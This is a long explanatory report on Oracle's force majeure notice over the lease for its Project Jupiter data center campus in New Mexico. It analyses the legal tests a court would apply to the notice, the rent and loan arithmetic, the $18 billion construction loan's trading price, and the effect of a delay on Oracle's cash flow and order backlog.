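Under American law, a company can declare force majeure only if its contract allows it, and the wording of the clause determines which events count and what relief follows. If Blue Owl disputed Oracle's notice, Oracle would generally have to prove that the clause covers the event, that the event was outside Oracle's control and caused its failure to perform, that Oracle tried to avoid the failure, and that it gave notice in time.

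The law that governs the lease is unknown. The campus is in New Mexico, but the parties to a large lease can choose another state's law. The choice could matter because New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly, while Delaware courts are more willing to enforce broad wording between experienced companies, according to *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide for companies in these disputes. New Mexico has little law on the subject. In *Maralex Resources, Inc. v. Gilbreath* (2003), Chief Justice Petra Maes wrote that the state had no earlier cases interpreting such a clause. Her court relied on the clause's wording and on the Texas Court of Appeals' decision in *Sun Operating Ltd. Pship v. Holt* (1998).

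### Whether the clause covers a power delay

Judges start with the list of events in the clause. In the leading New York case, *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987), Kel Kim had leased an empty supermarket to run as a roller rink and promised to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. When its policy ran out in 1986, it could find only $500,000 of coverage. The lease excused delays caused by labor disputes, failure of utility service, restrictive government rules and "other similar causes". The New York Court of Appeals held that the missing insurance was neither on the list nor similar to anything on it, and Kel Kim lost its lease. The court reasoned that the listed events interfere with running a business on the premises, whereas the insurance protected the landlord's finances.

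A late power supply looks much more like the events on that list than missing insurance does, but Oracle could not be sure of winning under Kel Kim's clause. "Failure of utility service" most naturally means that a working supply stops, and the campus's computers have never had one. A pending state air permit is not clearly a restrictive rule either.

Newer clauses can avoid this argument. Quinn Emanuel recommends naming permitting and utility connection delays in data center contracts. Kilpatrick's *The unique schedule risk of government action in data center construction*, written for builders, suggests also covering moratoriums, lawsuits seeking injunctions and new regulation. If Oracle's lease lists permitting delays and court orders, Oracle passes this test easily.

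Otherwise, Oracle would need a catch-all phrase such as "other cause beyond the control" of the party. Maes limited that phrase to outside forces like those the clause listed, and gave natural disasters and governmental decisions as examples. Her reading would help Oracle, since the land commissioner's refusal of a pipeline route is a governmental decision. Catch-alls sometimes excuse a party under New York law too. In *JN Contemporary Art v. Phillips Auctioneers* (2022), a federal appeals court applying that law let an auction house end a contract because of the pandemic, although the clause listed natural disasters but not disease.

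### Whether the delay was outside Oracle's control

In *Maralex*, the Gilbreath family held an oil and gas lease that would end if their well stopped producing. The well stopped producing in December 1990 and did not start again until March. The family blamed high pressure in a pipeline owned by El Paso Natural Gas, the company whose network is supposed to feed Project Jupiter. Maes accepted that a problem in the pipeline could be beyond their control, but not low pressure in their own well. They lost because they had no evidence that the pipeline caused the stoppage.

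By that standard, much of the delay at Project Jupiter came from outside the project. The land commissioner twice refused the pipeline's route, and the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding for 25 days. Rao (2026), in *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks*, likewise attributed the problem to officials who delayed the necessary permits.

Blue Owl would reply that Oracle took on this risk. Oracle is reportedly responsible for securing power, which may mean that it promised to arrange and pay for it. The clause could then still excuse a delay, since a force majeure claim always concerns something a party had promised to do. But Oracle may instead have agreed to bear the consequences if the power came late for any reason, which would leave the clause with little to excuse. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies to settle such questions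 with a "power responsibility matrix", which shows who must obtain the fuel, emissions permits and generating equipment.

Oracle's own decisions also weaken its case. Its switch to fuel cells, for example, required a new permit review. Quinn Emanuel cites *Macalloy Corp. v. Metallurg* (2001), in which a New York court refused to excuse a company that had chosen to close its plant because environmental rules were costly. Oracle's switch is easier to defend because it was meant to keep the project moving, but Blue Owl could ask a court not to excuse any months of delay that the switch added.

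It is also unclear who controls Yucca, the company that applied for the air permit. Oracle could blame any mistakes in the application on its landlord if Yucca answers to Blue Owl's side, but would be responsible for them itself if Yucca answers to Oracle.

### Foreseeable events

Some clauses cover only events that nobody could have predicted. A lease in the records of the City of Everett, Washington, lists interruption of utility services but defines force majeure as "an unforeseeable cause". When a clause doesn't mention foreseeability, some judges add the requirement. A New York court, in a ruling published by Leagle, rejected a related defense, impossibility, from plaintiffs who could not get enough water pressure to install sprinklers. The court held that they could have foreseen the problem and guarded against it in the contract.

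Oracle would struggle to show that a permit delay surprised it. In September 2025, the companies behind the campus promised the county that they would obtain any air permits the state required. Power was already a familiar problem at other data centers. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) cited research showing that 26% of the 110 data centers planned for 2025 ran late. Lawsuits were also common. Gibson Dunn's *Navigating Data Center Development Risks and Emerging Litigation Trends* (2026), an April law firm presentation, listed residents' challenges to data center approvals in several states.

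A court would look at what the parties knew when they signed, but neither company has published the lease date. Oracle could argue that it foresaw a slow permit but not a Supreme Court stay or a fight over 0.6 mile of state land. If the lease names permitting delays, foreseeability should matter much less, because the parties evidently foresaw them and agreed how to treat them.

### Whether the outside events caused the delay

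A force majeure clause excuses only delay that the event causes. Quinn Emanuel describes *NextEra Energy Marketing v. Macquarie Energy* (2025), a dispute over gas deliveries during a severe winter storm in Texas. The seller blamed government orders, but it had moved the buyer down its delivery list hours before officials issued them. The judge held that the orders were not the cause. In a New York ruling published by FindLaw, a company blamed a snowstorm for a missed shipment, but its own letter showed that the main reason was a subcontractor's demand for more money.

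Oracle has a similar difficulty because several things delayed the power supply at once. The Supreme Court's stay was too short to account for a year's delay. The pipeline lost its fast-track approval partly because Transwestern had not supplied a required finding about historic sites. In October, the developers joined the state in asking for a later permit hearing, so Oracle could hardly blame the state alone for the time lost after that.

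If gas cannot arrive until late 2027, a month lost on the permit may not change the opening date. Oracle would need a detailed schedule showing how many days of delay each event caused, and a court might excuse only some of those days.

### Whether Oracle tried to avoid the delay, and at what cost

Courts expect a party to look for another way to perform, and they rarely accept higher cost as an excuse. In *J.P. Morgan Ventures Energy v. Miami Wind I* (2022), which Quinn Emanuel also describes, wind farm owners failed to deliver electricity during the same Texas storm. The New York court held that their contract did not limit them to power from their own turbines, so they should have bought power elsewhere despite the high price. A federal court in Texas was more lenient in *LNG Americas v. Chevron Natural Gas* (2023), because the market price of gas had become "totally disproportionate"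 to the contract price.

If Oracle promised power from any source, the trucked gas and grid connection it has discussed both weaken its claim. Trucked gas would cost about four times as much as pipeline gas, but prices rose far more than that during the Texas storm. KSL reported that Oracle was seeking to protect itself from potential cost increases. If that is its main complaint, most courts would reject it.

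Oracle has a reasonable answer, because it does not fully control either substitute. Trucked gas is useless until the state permits the fuel cells, and county commissioners objected to the grid connection. The lease may also limit how much Oracle must spend. A sample clause published by Law Insider requires a tenant to reschedule work where feasible, but not to pay for overtime unless the landlord agrees to cover it.

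For leased goods, a section in Justia's *2018 New Mexico Statutes* (2018) requires the supplier to offer a commercially reasonable substitute, and the customer to accept it, if the agreed type of carrier becomes unavailable. The rule does not apply to buildings, but a judge might apply the same reasoning to using trucks in place of a pipeline. A stricter official comment, which Justia prints with the state's rules on sales, excuses sellers only if they took "all due measures" to make sure their source would not fail.

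### Why Oracle gave notice early

Oracle sent its notice more than a year before the campus is due to open. That is normal, because the deadline for giving notice often runs from the force majeure event, not from the date a party later misses. Quinn Emanuel puts the usual period at 10 to 30 days. In *In re Magna Entertainment* (2012), a bankruptcy court accepted that a force majeure event had happened but refused an extension because the party had not followed the notice procedure. *Data Centers in Dispute* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, warns that a late notice can bar an otherwise valid claim.

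Whether Oracle gave notice in time depends on which event it cited and when it sent the notice, neither of which is public. By 24 September, when Bloomberg reported the notice, 72 days had passed since the date of the land commissioner's second refusal, 41 since Transwestern postponed the pipeline, and 32 since the Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding. A notice sent that day would have missed a 30-day deadline for all three. But Oracle may well have sent it earlier, and some contracts, like the one in *NextEra*, require notice only "as soon as reasonably possible".

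Sending a notice early also carries risk. Quinn Emanuel warns that if the claim fails, the other side may treat the notice as a repudiation (a declaration that the sender will not perform), demand assurances, or in some cases end the contract. Oracle publicly described its notice as a routine way to preserve its rights, which fits Quinn Emanuel's advice not to claim too much. But Blue Owl could quote Oracle's assurance that the project is on schedule and argue that there is no delay to excuse yet.

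### Why rent can stay due when a date moves

Many leases exclude payments from the force majeure clause because a storm or a missing permit can stop construction but rarely prevents a bank transfer. The landlord also needs the rent to repay its loans. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a law firm's briefing on data center finance, explains that investors lend against the rent, so they resist leases that let a tenant leave or stop paying indefinitely because power arrives late. The firm recommends capping any reduction in rent when the grid cuts supply.

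During the pandemic, governments closed businesses that still owed rent, and courts had to decide whether these clauses excused them from paying. In *Simon Property Group v. Regal Entertainment Group* (2022), a Delaware court held that the shutdown of a mall did not excuse the cinema chain Regal. A bankruptcy judge in Chicago reduced a restaurant's rent in *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), because its lease listed government action among the excusing events and Illinois had banned indoor dining. The restaurant still owed part of the rent because it could have used its kitchen for takeout.

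New Mexico's courts favor the landlord when the lease gives the tenant no relief. In *Wood v. Bartolino* (1944), Justice Brice held that the tenants of a filling station in Raton still owed their $100 monthly rent after wartime rationing ended the tourist traffic and they tried to give up the lease. He wrote that if tenants could ever escape rent this way, it would be only where the law absolutely prohibited their business. New Mexico has delayed one way of powering the Santa Teresa data center but has not prohibited the data center itself.

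Even when a tenant must keep paying, a force majeure clause can still help by delaying a rent increase. Law Insider's sample clause moves both the start and the end of the lease by one day for each day of delay. If an outside event delayed a building by 200 days, a 15-year lease would start and end 200 days late, and the landlord would still collect 15 years of rent. *A Cure for the Common Coronavirus*, by the New Mexico law firm Modrall Sperling, describes a similar rule for federal oil and gas leases, whose initial term is extended by the length of the suspension.

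The Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg describes Oracle's notice in much the same way. Oracle would pay the lower development-stage rent for longer, and Blue Owl would receive the full rent for the planned number of years, starting later. This is compatible with the Wall Street Journal's report that Oracle owes rent whether or not the site has power, as relayed by Mark (2026) in *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms*, because Oracle could owe rent throughout and still dispute which rent applies.

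A tenant may need a force majeure clause because leases for unfinished buildings commonly let the landlord charge full rent from the planned date if the tenant causes a delay. If Oracle's lease has such a term, a late power supply would count as Oracle's delay unless the force majeure clause excused it.

*Maralex* gives Oracle some support. Maes wrote that a force majeure event would have excused the Gilbreaths from a payment that lessees can make instead of producing gas, so both sides would have shared the loss. Oracle could argue that it owes full rent only for a finished campus and that the landlord should share the cost of waiting for one.

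### The wording that would decide the dispute

Oracle's strongest argument is that it promised a particular gas-fired microgrid, that public authorities delayed both the plant and its fuel, and that it wants only more time before full rent begins. Blue Owl's strongest argument is that Oracle promised power by a certain date, knew that permits were uncertain, and could still pay for another source of power. Both arguments fit the public facts, so the outcome would probably depend on a few phrases in the lease.

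| Question | Wording that would help Oracle | Wording that would help Blue Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count? | Permitting delays, court orders, government action or inaction | A short list of disasters, or an exclusion for failures of supply |
| What did Oracle promise? | To build the microgrid | To provide power from any source |
| Must the event be a surprise? | No mention of foreseeability | Only "unforeseeable" causes |
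| How serious must the effect be? | The event "delays" or "hinders" performance | The event "prevents" performance |
| What must Oracle spend to avoid delay? | Reasonable efforts, with a limit on cost | All available means, with higher cost no excuse |
| What relief follows? | Full rent starts later | Full rent starts on a fixed date regardless |

The last row matters most because if full rent starts on a fixed date whatever happens, Oracle could pass every other test and still gain nothing. The account from Reuters' source suggests that the date can move, but a judge or arbitrator would apply the lease's terms.

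### Comparable disputes

No published ruling appears to have decided whether late power or a late permit excuses a party to a data center contract. Arbitrators may have ruled on this privately. The law firm BCLP notes that landlords and tenants generally prefer to arbitrate major disputes, partly because arbitration is confidential.

WilmerHale wrote in September that data center disputes were only beginning to emerge. One of its examples was a dispute over late structural steel in Huntsville, Alabama, in which a subcontractor several tiers below the owner sued the steel supplier, the general contractor and the owner's companies over its extra costs. The subcontractor had no direct contract with the general contractor or the owner's companies, and the court dismissed its claims against them for the value of its work. Oracle could face a similar chain of claims if the delay at Project Jupiter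 spread to its contractors.

The closest public dispute over power is between NV Energy, a Nevada utility, and Tract, a data center developer. According to Latitude Media's *Is the utility data center honeymoon over*, they disagree about how much power Tract's sites should get and at what rates. Tract wanted private arbitration, and NV Energy sued to keep the matter before state regulators. As reported, neither side relies on force majeure.

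WilmerHale describes cases from other industries in which tribunals found that a state had breached a treaty protecting foreign investors because a local government refused permits that other authorities had led the investor to expect. Authorities are similarly split over Project Jupiter, since the county approved its tax relief but a state official refused its pipeline. But Oracle is an American company building in the United States, so it would have to rely on its lease and on American courts.

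## What Oracle pays if the campus opens late

Oracle will probably owe rent on Project Jupiter no matter how late the campus opens. The notice seems to concern only when that rent goes up. By Reuters' figures, postponing the increase by a year would save Oracle about $60 million. Interest on the project's loan could exceed $1 billion over the same year, and Oracle reportedly has to cover it whether or not the notice succeeds.

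### Where the rent goes

Blue Owl typically finances Oracle's large sites by setting up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one site, according to the Financial Times report *Oracle’s $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo after Blue Owl funding talks* (2025). That company borrows from outside lenders, and Oracle signs a long lease at the outset. Business Recorder, citing the Financial Times, called Blue Owl the primary backer of Oracle's largest US data center projects.

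At Project Jupiter, the $18 billion loan covers about 86% of the $21 billion raised for construction. Blue Owl's $3 billion of equity, the owner's own money, covers the rest. Equity takes the first losses, so the campus's value could fall about 14% below $21 billion before it was worth less than the loan. Lenders have more protection at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, where Blue Owl borrowed about $10 billion and invested about $3 billion, making equity 23% of the total.

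Oracle's payments must first cover the cost of the loan, and the rest is Blue Owl's return. In the Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg carried, the unnamed source said Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity during development and expects about 11% after completion. The 11% is a "levered yield", meaning the yearly income left after the loan's costs, divided by the equity.

Oracle also bears the risk of higher interest rates if, as the source said, it is responsible for the debt costs. A rise of one percentage point would add $180 million a year to the interest on $18 billion, three times the yearly difference between Blue Owl's two rates of return.

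Tenants don't usually pay rent before they can use a building, but Oracle's development-stage rent gives Blue Owl income during construction. This probably made the investment easier to sell to Blue Owl's clients. It is unclear from the source whether Oracle pays this rent in cash every month or defers some of it.

Blue Owl may also hope to profit by selling its stake or replacing the construction loan with a larger, cheaper one. The Financial Times reported that Blue Owl was aiming for returns as high as 25% at Abilene, far above an 11% yield. Nobody has reported a comparable target for New Mexico, but a delay would hurt profit from a sale or refinancing more than it would hurt the rent. An investor who doubles its money in three years earns about 26% a year, but only about 19% a year if doubling takes four.

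### Why lenders ask for a hell-or-high-water lease

Under an ordinary commercial lease, a tenant may be able to pay less rent after a fire, deduct money the landlord owes it, or leave if the building becomes unusable. A hell-or-high-water lease removes those rights. The tenant must pay in full and on time, even while suing the landlord for damages.

Lenders want a lease that Oracle cannot escape because the company that owns the campus has only Oracle's rent to repay them with. If Oracle could withhold rent over a power failure, the banks would have to judge the air permit, the pipeline and the builder's competence before lending. Since it can't, they can concentrate on whether Oracle will be able to pay. Peck (2026) noted in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that Oracle's commitment to lease the campus helped the developers get the $18 billion.

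The practice is common in equipment leasing. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model business laws that US states have adopted, a business cannot revoke its promise to pay under a finance lease once it has accepted the equipment. The code's rule does not cover buildings, so the parties to a data center lease have to write their own. They can make the promise absolute from the day they sign or only from the day the tenant accepts a finished building.

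If the protection starts only at completion, Oracle might have more room to dispute rent now, while the campus is unfinished, than it would later. But the reported ban on termination suggests that it has little room even now.

### Three press accounts of the lease

Bloomberg published the first account, which left the most questions unanswered. In the version BNN Bloomberg relayed, Oracle was "attempting" to delay payments, but it was unclear which payments or whether the attempt would succeed. A reader could easily have concluded that Oracle wanted to stop paying rent until the power arrived.

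Reuters' source described something narrower, a later start for the full rent. On this account Oracle never stops paying.

The Wall Street Journal reported on how binding the lease is. According to a short blog post by Mark, the Journal said the lease has hell-or-high-water terms, but the post quotes no language from the lease. The post also repeats details that Reuters had published a day earlier, so it is weak evidence that the Journal confirmed each of them independently.

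The post goes further than Reuters by calling the notice an attempt to "pause or defer" rent. A pause would be hard to reconcile with a lease that requires rent even without power. The post also describes the loan as debt "underlying" Blue Owl's $3 billion stake, but the loan and the stake are separate sums, and the lenders get paid first.

Oracle remains the tenant in all three accounts, which are consistent if "delaying payments" means delaying the increase to full rent. They conflict only if Bloomberg's sources meant that Oracle wants to stop paying altogether, which is more than the other two accounts suggest the lease allows.

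Under the reported lease terms, Oracle might pay less for a year of waiting, but it cannot get out of the lease. That is evidence against Peck's view that the notice should comfort Oracle's bondholders because large technology companies can apparently back away from data center commitments.

### A one-year delay in figures

Based on Reuters' figures, Blue Owl's yearly return on $3 billion is $270 million at 9% and $330 million at 11%. The difference is $60 million a year, or $5 million a month.

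The table compares opening on time with opening one year late. It assumes full rent lasts 15 years, as in Oracle's Abilene lease, because nobody has reported the length of the New Mexico lease. It also assumes that if the notice fails, full rent starts and ends on the original dates. The amounts are illustrative and include only Blue Owl's return, not the cost of the loan.

| | Opens on time | One year late, notice succeeds | One year late, notice fails |
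|---|---|---|---|
| Return paid in the first year after the planned opening | $330 million | $270 million | $330 million |
| Years at the full rate | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Years of full rent with a working campus | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Total paid after the planned opening date | $4.95 billion | $5.22 billion | $4.95 billion |

If the notice succeeded, Oracle would pay $60 million less in the year of the delay but $270 million more in total. In return, it would have a working campus for all 15 years of the lease. If the notice failed, Oracle would pay the full rate for a year in which it could not use the campus, and the lease would still end on the original date.

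The lease may instead run for 15 years from the actual opening, even if the notice fails. Oracle would then pay the full rate for 16 years, a total of $5.28 billion, and a successful notice would save it $60 million.

Blue Owl might not lose much if Oracle's notice succeeds. Under the table's assumptions, it would give up $60 million in the first year and receive an extra $330 million 15 years later. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the later payment is worth about $104 million at the time of the delay, so Blue Owl would gain. It would break even at a rate of about 12%. An investor hoping for a 25% annual return would lose from the delay, but the loss would be small compared with $3 billion of equity.

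The delay may not affect the whole campus at once. If the rent rises separately for each of the four data centers and they carry equal shares, each one that opened a year late would account for $15 million of the difference. If the first opened on time and the other three opened a year late, the notice's value would fall to $45 million.

### Interest on the loan

The loan costs far more than the gap between the two rents. Power Progress' *Banks back $18bn Oracle-linked data centre project in US*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the banks were discussing a rate 2.5 percentage points above the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR). SOFR, the rate at which financial firms borrow cash overnight against US government debt, changes daily and was about 4% when the banks were arranging the loan in November 2025.

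At that level, the loan would cost 6.5% a year. The table shows the yearly interest on the full $18 billion at several SOFR levels, using the margin under discussion in 2025. The final margin has not been made public.

| SOFR | Rate on the loan | Interest per year | $60 million as a share of the interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.5% | $990 million | 6.1% |
| 3.5% | 6.0% | $1.08 billion | 5.6% |
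| 4% | 6.5% | $1.17 billion | 5.1% |

Even if SOFR fell to zero, the 2.5-point margin would cost $450 million a year. If SOFR were 4%, Oracle would pay about $1.5 billion for a one-year delay, counting interest and Blue Owl's return. The notice would reduce that by about 4%, to about $1.44 billion. If the campus opened two years late, as in SemiAnalysis' most pessimistic estimate, the notice would save $120 million, while interest would exceed $2.3 billion.

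These figures assume the owner has borrowed the whole $18 billion. Construction borrowers usually draw a loan in stages and pay only a small fee on the unused part, so the interest today may be well below $1 billion. By the planned opening in 2028, most of the money will probably have been spent on the buildings. The owner may also have fixed some of its interest cost through a separate contract, which would make changes in SOFR matter less.

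The comparison leaves out repayment of the loan itself, rent increases in later years, taxes and operating costs. It also leaves out the cost of the fuel cells, any trucked gas, and any computers Oracle buys before it can switch them on. Oracle would also receive its income from OpenAI later, and that delay could matter more than the rent.

Another omission is the developers' agreement with Doña Ana County, which requires them to commit to investing at least $50 billion within the first five years, according to Mason (2026), an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence. The construction financing covers less than half of that. Most of the rest would presumably be spent on computers, which Oracle has little reason to install in buildings without power. A long delay could therefore cause the developers to miss the target, although Mason did not describe the penalty for missing it.

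### Who made the loan

In late 2025, about 20 banks agreed to lend the money, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ acted as administrative agents, which handle payments and communication between the borrower and the other lenders. The loan is project finance, so lenders expect repayment from the project's income rather than from its owners' other assets.

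The original banks planned to sell parts of the loan to other banks and institutional investors, a process called syndication, and expected commitments by late November 2025. Syndication is normal for a loan of this size. Mason gives the example of a $6.92 billion loan to the data center company QTS in December 2025, which 11 lenders shared.

Ten months later, *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* (高) cited a Financial Times report that efforts to sell the loan to a wider group of investors had stalled. The banks had to keep more Oracle-related debt than they had planned. Banks must hold capital against their loans and usually limit how much they lend to any one company, so an unsold loan leaves them less room to lend for Oracle's next project.

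The loan had a four-year term with two possible one-year extensions, so it would fall due in late 2029, or in late 2031 if extended twice. The banks evidently expected the campus to be finished before late 2029, so that the owner could replace the construction loan with longer-term borrowing backed by the rent.

Public records show part of the security behind the lending. Mason found a deed of trust from November 2025 that secures a $4.5 billion line of credit with seven parcels of land in the county. Much like a mortgage, the deed gives lenders a claim on the property if the borrower does not pay. The credit line is exactly a quarter of $18 billion, and the campus is to have four data centers, so the banks may have divided the loan by building. If they did, each part could have its own deadlines.

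The county owns the site on paper, which complicates that security. In such arrangements, lenders usually take a claim on the companies' lease from the county and on any property the companies own. A breach that ended the lease could damage the lenders' claim, so they have a reason to want the dispute over grid power settled.

### The loan's price before and after the notice

On 18 September, six days before news of the notice, banks including Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting the loan at 89 to 91 cents per dollar owed, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Healthy loans usually trade close to par, or one dollar per dollar owed. At the quoted prices, 高 valued the whole loan at about $16 billion to $16.4 billion.

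A price below par does not reduce what the borrower owes. If a bank bought a loan at 100 and sells it at 90, it loses 10 cents on the dollar, but the new owner is still owed the full dollar. A bank that keeps the loan can still get all its money back, though it may have to record a loss in the meantime, depending on its accounting method.

The discount gives a buyer a higher return for taking the risk. If SOFR stayed at 4%, someone who paid par would earn 6.5% a year whether the borrower repaid in late 2029 or used both extensions. Someone who paid 90 cents on the dollar in September 2026 would earn roughly 10.5% a year if the borrower repaid in late 2029, but about 9% if it used both extensions, because the ten-cent gain would come two years later.

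The loan's interest rate moves with SOFR, so a general rise in interest rates does not explain the discount. Buyers more likely wanted extra return because they doubted the project or Oracle, or because too many banks wanted to sell at once. 钛媒体 blamed local opposition in its headline. 高 emphasized Oracle's continued borrowing and its weaker credit, after the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July to one level above junk, the category for riskier borrowers.

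The notice seems to have barely moved the debt's price. *Oracle Declares Force Majeure on $165 Billion Project Jupiter Data Center* (Duprey, 2026) reported on the morning of 24 September that the debt was trading below 90 cents, within or just under the previous week's range, though it may have used quotes from before the news. A discount of nine to 11 cents is worth $1.6 billion to $2 billion, about 30 times the $60 million that a year's delay in full rent would cost Blue Owl.

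The notice had a clearer effect on other debt connected with Oracle. Peck reported that the cost of insuring against an Oracle default rose that day. Investors also demanded a larger premium to hold notes for other data centers where Oracle would be the tenant, though the premium soon fell part of the way back. Those data centers are not part of the New Mexico dispute, so investors were apparently worried about Oracle as well as the campus. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, read the notice as a sign that Oracle itself now saw more risk. That reading seems more useful to a lender than the small change in rent.

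*A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the Dutch bank ING was auctioning about a dozen data center loans in November, including a $25 million piece linked to the New Mexico campus. The auction could set a more public price for the loans. Buyers had to submit sealed bids by 19 November. Bloomberg attributed news of the sale to unnamed people, and ING had not confirmed it.

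The auction is weak evidence that the loan is in trouble. Ehsan pointed out that a bank might sell to reduce its exposure to one industry or to free up capital, and that nobody had described any of the loans as impaired. The New Mexico piece was 5% of the package and less than 0.2% of the $18 billion. But a sale at a large discount could force other holders to reconsider what their own pieces were worth.

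By 18 November, the French bank Société Générale was also looking for buyers. 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026) put the two banks' planned sales at up to $800 million, including debt for several projects connected to Oracle, and linked the sales to fears of tighter regulation after the midterm elections. No winning bid for the New Mexico portion appears to be public, so the September quotes are still the best guide to its price.

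### What the lenders could lose

A late opening alone should not stop lenders from receiving interest, provided Oracle pays the debt costs throughout. Repaying the principal is the greater problem. If the campus opened in 2029 or 2030, as SemiAnalysis' estimate implies, the loan could reach its first repayment date before the campus was complete. The owner would then need an extension or new lenders willing to finance an unfinished site.

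Extensions often come with conditions, and a borrower that misses a construction deadline may not meet them. Hoffman (2026), in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, described these financings as a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and milestone payments, where one failure can expose backers and insurers to losses. A delay could therefore cause a default under the loan agreement even if Oracle had never missed a rent payment. The banks would probably rather grant more time, perhaps for a fee or a higher rate, than take over a half-built campus.

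The lenders may also be able to redirect Blue Owl's income. According to *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, by the law firm White & Case, data center loans increasingly combine financial tests from project finance with cash sweeps from property lending. A cash sweep gives lenders money that would normally go to the owner. If the New Mexico loan has one and the delay triggers it, Blue Owl could lose the use of its $270 million a year even while Oracle kept paying what the lease required.

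A decline in Oracle's credit would be more serious, because the hell-or-high-water terms tie the loan closely to one company. Lenders could be hurt before any payment was missed. Another downgrade would give Oracle's debt a junk rating, which would prevent some investors from buying it, and the owner would find it harder to replace the loan in 2029.

Even a hell-or-high-water lease would not fully protect the lenders if Oracle went bankrupt. US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant reject a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, with the 15% capped at three years. Many courts apply the 15% to the time left on the lease. With 15 years left, the limit would be two and a quarter years of rent, or about $3.4 billion at the illustrative full payment of $1.5 billion a year. The landlord would have to share whatever Oracle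 had left with other creditors, and the lenders would have to recover most of their $18 billion from the buildings. The limit would not apply if a court treated the lease as a disguised loan. The risk of bankruptcy is remote, since Oracle is still rated investment grade.

If the campus never got power, the lenders would depend on Oracle even more. Empty data centers near Santa Teresa would be worth far less than they cost, since any other tenant would also have to find electricity. By the Journal's account, Oracle would still have to pay rent. But Reuters' source described a notice that postpones the full rent, and if the force majeure event never ended, that delay could in principle be indefinite. Lenders would normally insist on a final date after which the full rent starts regardless. Without one, Oracle might keep paying the interest and Blue Owl's 9% but never start paying the full rent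 that was supposed to support a new loan.

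## What a delay does to Oracle's cash flow and order backlog

A three-month delay at Project Jupiter could postpone roughly $7 billion of Oracle's revenue from OpenAI, and plausibly between $2 billion and $12 billion. The notice would save Oracle about $15 million in rent over those three months. Oracle can probably absorb a delay of that length, but it has less cash to spare than the other large cloud companies, and it has promised investors a sharp improvement in the same year the campus should be starting up.

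### How an order becomes revenue

When a customer signs a contract for computing capacity, Oracle adds the value to its order backlog, which it reports as remaining performance obligations. It can't count any of that as revenue until it has leased a site, filled it with computers, brought in power, tested the machines and handed them over. It then records revenue month by month as it supplies the computing. Some customers pay in advance, which gives Oracle the cash long before it can report the revenue.

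Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion at the end of August, $209 billion more than a year earlier. It expects about 13% of that, or $86 billion, to become revenue within 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). The other $578 billion is due later, and much of it depends on data centers that are not running yet.

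A delay at the campus does not shrink the backlog, because an order stays in it until Oracle delivers or the customer gets out of the contract. The backlog is therefore a poor guide to whether construction is on time. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*, said in 2025 that Oracle gets the money its customers have committed as long as construction "does not hit any snags".

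### Costs that start before the power does

Oracle reportedly can't postpone the campus's development-stage rent or the interest on its construction loan. Gas, maintenance and most of the operating staff cost little until the plant runs.

The computers are the largest cost, and Oracle has more control over when it pays for them. At an illustrative $35 billion per gigawatt for AI chips and related equipment, filling one of the campus's four data centers would cost about $21 billion. If Oracle bought that equipment on the original schedule and spread its cost over six years, a three-month wait for power would use up about $900 million of its value. The loss might not show in Oracle's earnings at first, because companies generally start depreciating equipment when it is ready for use. But the chips would be three months older when they went into use, and newer ones would be on sale.

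Oracle could avoid this by ordering the chips later, if its suppliers agree, or by sending them to a campus that has power. In a little over three months to early September, it delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to customers, along with 850 megawatts of capacity. At that ratio of chips to power, one data center at Project Jupiter would need about 215,000 chips. Demand for chips elsewhere also seems strong. According to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips in the quarter, and Oracle renewed or resold chip capacity at a 20% premium.

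Under some contracts, the customer bears the cost of idle chips. Oracle said that by the end of May, customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts. Most of the contracts it added in the first half of 2026 worked this way. OpenAI signed its main contract in 2025, and it is unclear who will pay for the chips in New Mexico.

The fuel cells are harder to assess because Oracle's payment terms with Bloom Energy are not public. Oracle could send some of the cells to other sites while it waits for the air permit.

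### Oracle's warrant in Bloom Energy

Oracle also has a financial interest in Bloom. *Oracle got Bloom warrant valued at $251.6 million* (Willis, 2026) describes a warrant of that value that Bloom gave Oracle as the two companies expanded their partnership. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy a company's shares at a set price, so it becomes more valuable as the shares rise. Bloom later issued Oracle nearly 250,000 more shares, worth $72.3 million, as part of the same transaction. Their agreement dates from October 2025, six months before Oracle announced fuel cells for Project Jupiter. Neither company has explained how much of the arrangement relates to the campus.

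For Oracle, the warrant works much like a discount on fuel cells, except that its size depends on Bloom's share price. Large orders from Oracle tend to raise that price. A long delay at one of Bloom's biggest projects could lower it, so the warrant would lose value while Oracle waited for the campus.

Together, the warrant and the extra shares were worth $324 million, about 1% of what Oracle spent on capital projects last quarter. That is probably too little to have determined how Oracle would power the campus, but Blue Owl could still mention the warrant and shares in a dispute over the switch to fuel cells.

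### Oracle's cash, debt and credit ratings

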